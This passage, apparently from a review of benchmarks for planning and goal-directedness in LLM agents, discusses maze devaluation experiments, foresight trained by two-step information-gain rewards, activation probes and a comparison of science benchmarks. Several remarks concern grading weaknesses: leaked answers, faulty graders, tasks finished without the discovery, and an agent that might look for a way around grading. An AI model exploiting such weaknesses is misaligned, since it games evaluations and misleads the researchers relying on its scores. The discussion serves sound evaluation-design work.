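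In the eight-mechanism example, suppose separate tests show that an agent can build, read and probe without mistakes. If it succeeds 62.5% of the time, and blind guessing counts as random performance, its goal-directedness is (0.625 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) ≈ 0.57. The agent may not have tried hard, or it may never have seen how building would help. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the model understands how the subtasks fit together. They found in the logs that models nearly always did, although some tasks needed a hint. A benchmark for planning can't assume this, but it could ask the agent to estimate its chances of success with and without the instrument. An agent that answers 100% and 62.5%, then keeps probing without building the instrument, understands the problem but isn't acting on it.

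Arghal and colleagues' mazes include a version close to outcome devaluation. When the goal square was behind a locked door, the agent, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, picked up the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games in its training data. The fall from 100% to 17% is good evidence that the agent picked up the key mostly because it was useful, and the remaining 17% looks like habit. However, the agent could see the whole maze, so it fetched the key to reach a place rather than to find something out.

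An agent may form habits during a long run. In *Technical Report* (2025), agents worked on an instrumental goal before returning to their main one. The longer they spent on the instrumental goal, the further the goals they stated at the end were from the one in their instructions. A benchmark should therefore change the goal both at the start and after an agent has built many instruments, since by then the agent is more like an overtrained mouse.

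### Foresight learned in training

An agent can pass many of these tests without planning during the test. Training may have rewarded actions that proved useful later, so the agent now takes the right first step automatically, like a chess player who has memorised an opening.

Kriz and colleagues trained this kind of foresight into a small language model. In one of their tasks, adapted from the existing Cube-NM test, a patient has one of 32 diseases and the agent can choose from 25 medical tests. Twenty-four of the tests form three groups of eight, and only one group works on a given patient. The remaining test shows which group works but reveals nothing about the disease.

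Kriz and colleagues trained one copy of the model to maximise the expected information gain (EIG) of its next test. They trained another copy on the next two tests together:

reward = EIG of the next test + 0.9 × EIG of the one after.

Finding out which group works earns nothing by itself, but it earns something under the two-step reward because the next test can come from the right group. The table shows how often a separate program could identify the disease from the results.

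| Tests used | One-step reward | Two-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 21.9% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 30.2% | 75.0% |

The second copy almost always started with the test that reveals the working group. After one test it still did no better than guessing (1/32, or 3.1%), but after five it was far ahead.

This is clear evidence of foresight, but not of the model planning while it was choosing tests. The model wrote no reasoning, and each test kept the same label throughout training and evaluation, so it could have learned a fixed opening, such as always starting with a test labelled 17, and then picked from the list of working tests that the opening produced. The comparison also uses only one training run for each reward.

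Looking ahead helped much less in Twenty Questions, where the model has to guess an animal. Training on two-step rewards raised the information gained over three questions by about 0.017 bits per question, while a typical question by the one-step model yields about 0.48 bits. In simulated games with GPT-5, the best question for the next answer alone was often not the best over several questions, especially early in the game. But choosing it made little difference, since after two questions an average of 28.0 possible animals remained when questions were chosen for the next answer alone, and 25.8 when they were chosen by looking two steps ahead.

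Developers have a practical reason to train models to plan ahead, because calculating ahead before each question is slow. A method that estimates the value of each question during the game took 2,376 seconds per game, while Kriz and colleagues' one-step model took 39. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) report a similar saving in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. They rewarded a model for the information in its next question and for guessing correctly within three turns. This training more than doubled the success rate of the smaller of their two base models, with less than 1/25 of the computation the slower method needed.

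### Whether changed rules can tell the two apart

Changing the rules between games should show whether an agent has memorised its opening. In Kriz and colleagues' disease task, an evaluator could shuffle the labels before every game and describe each test's function in words. In some games, the evaluator could also tell the agent which group works, making the usual first test unnecessary. A model that only knows which label to pick first would then drop to roughly one-step performance.

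*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) suggests a control that would help here: comparing the trained model with a "told copy", the same model before training, which is given the training history in words. In this case, the evaluator could tell the untrained copy which label to start with. If the copy then did as well as the trained model, training would have taught the model little beyond that one fact. If the copy did much worse, the evaluator would first have to check whether a model this small can use such advice at all.

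Kriz and colleagues tested transfer, but mainly for models trained on one-step rewards. A model trained to reason before asking about animals also solved more games about plants, celebrities and countries. A model trained to ask without reasoning first did worse than the untrained model on plants. In a separate experiment, a model that had practised guessing diseases collected better evidence in simulated medical interviews. The share of correct diagnoses rose from 90.5% to 94.7% in dermatology and from 84.8% to 90.2% in specialties it hadn't practised, with standard errors of 2 to 4 points. So a model can apply a general skill of asking informative questions to new subjects. It is unknown whether two-step foresight also transfers.

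A sceptic can still explain successful transfer by supposing that training taught a more general rule, such as "First find out which tests work", which would survive any change of labels. But the more varied the changes, the more like planning the rule has to become. Suppose each world has 40 tools, and the decisive measurement requires three of them in a certain order, which the agent can work out from a description. There are 40 × 39 × 38 = 59,280 possible chains, and the prices and budget can vary too. An agent that builds the right tools in nearly all of these worlds, and refuses to build when the price is too high, can't be relying on a memorised list. The compact rule that would work is to plan, by tracing back from the measurement to the tools it needs and comparing their cost with the alternatives.

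Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent fits this reasoning. They say that a policy whose training has finished usually isn't an agent, because it can't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. They count the training process as an agent, because training in a changed world would have produced a different policy. They make the same point about a thermostat and its designer. But a language model can read a description of the changed world and adapt without further training. If it does so reliably, the model itself meets the definition.

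### Evidence from inside the model

Behaviour can't show the process that produced it, so some researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing its input. Arghal and colleagues trained a small decoder to predict the maze agent's next ten moves from these numbers. Before the model reasoned, the decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time (25% by chance) and the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time (0.1% by chance). After the model reasoned, it got the first move right 66% of the time. Random guessing is a weak baseline because moves in a maze often repeat, but the activations still contain some information about moves several steps ahead.

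That doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose its moves. The researchers also replaced activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, which is not much more specific than showing the model a different maze.

Schulz and Scheuber think such interventions matter more than behaviour, because an agent can solve a simple devaluation task in many ways. They propose training an agent until it acts from habit and then silencing the pathway that links the cue to the response. If habit caused the behaviour, the agent should become sensitive to consequences again, as the mice did. They add that this test is possible only in an agent whose habits and goal-directed processes have separate components.

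For the eight-mechanism example, the decisive experiment would be to find the agent's internal activity that represents what a reading will reveal and change it to represent a blank reading, without altering the instructions. An agent that plans should then stop building, while one following a learned habit should build anyway. The maze results suggest that nobody can yet make such a precise change reliably, so testing agents under a wide range of changed rules is more practical for now.

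### How the existing benchmarks compare

The two strongest newer tests each have a strength the other lacks. Kuroki and colleagues' catalysis test isolates language models' choice of experiments, and Hassoon and Dredze's circuit test has been proven to require lookahead.

| Requirement | ScienceAgentBench | BixBench | MLE-bench | PaperBench | DiscoveryWorld | Catalysis test | Circuit test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
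| New, hidden laws | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Simple controls | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Scarce experiments | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed recipes fail | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Greedy choice fails | No | No | No | No | Not shown | Not shown | Yes |
| Sealed grading | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Untested |
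| Changed goals or rules | No | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |

ScienceAgentBench and BixBench get most of their low ratings because their agents run no experiments and so have none to plan. Both keep the reference answers out of the agent's files, but ScienceAgentBench has had faulty graders, and BixBench's multiple-choice mode shows the right answer among the options.

MLE-bench and PaperBench limit the agent's time, and so, to some extent, the number of experiments it can run. In MLE-bench, agents score higher when they build on earlier results, so running a fixed list of programs would do worse. However, the benchmark's known leaks make its grading less reliable. In PaperBench, the paper already describes the experiments to run. The agent's code is rerun on a fresh machine, but a language model then does most of the grading and makes mistakes.

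DiscoveryWorld partly meets five requirements. Its 24 tasks vary widely. Reactor Lab has a hidden formula and requires adaptive experiments, while an agent can complete the protein task by measuring every species in any order. Agents choose from a short list of actions but still get lost. Experiments use up steps, but agents have plenty of steps. The grading is partly sound, but agents can sometimes finish a task without making the discovery. The Challenge version of Space Sick may defeat a greedy agent, but nobody has tested one on it.

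The catalysis test picks a mechanism from a list of 20 known ones and hides it from the agent. The agent can run only five experiments, and a program checks the result against the hidden mechanism. The test's fixed design spreads the experiments out evenly. A better fixed design might exist, so the evidence that such recipes fail is incomplete.

The circuit test generates new circuits and counts every action against the agent, but the tools an agent must build don't depend on earlier results, so a script with the right list could build them. Its best feature is a set of controls in which direct probes work well enough that the agent doesn't need to build anything. These controls change the rules in a way a planner should respond to, although the question never changes. The test's main limitation is that Hassoon and Dredze ran only hand-written planners on it, so no language model has a score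 and the grading hasn't been tested on an agent that might look for a way around it.

### Realism and control

A test that met every requirement would differ from real laboratory work. To know the best possible plan, its designers need a world small enough to solve exactly, with a complete list of possible experiments. Scientists usually have no such list and may have to think of an instrument before deciding whether to build it. A good score would show that an agent can plan experiments, but not that science often requires this skill.

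DiscoveryWorld has the opposite problem. An agent there has to notice what might matter, which is an important part of discovery, but its success also depends on navigation, memory and luck. A benchmark meant to detect planning should put control before realism, because a score that mixes all these factors doesn't show whether the agent planned well. Realism matters more for predicting whether the agent would be useful to a scientist.

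Designers could also present the same problem, such as the sixteen-mechanism one, both as a bare menu and as a settlement with doors, meters and colonists to talk to, keeping the prices and the best plan the same. An agent that plans well on the menu but fails in the settlement has trouble handling its surroundings. If it does well only in the settlement, it is probably relying on familiar names and habits. DiscoveryWorld could become such a test with modest changes, including a price for each measurement, some useless instruments, and a version of Space Sick in which the colonists only want to know whether one meal is safe.
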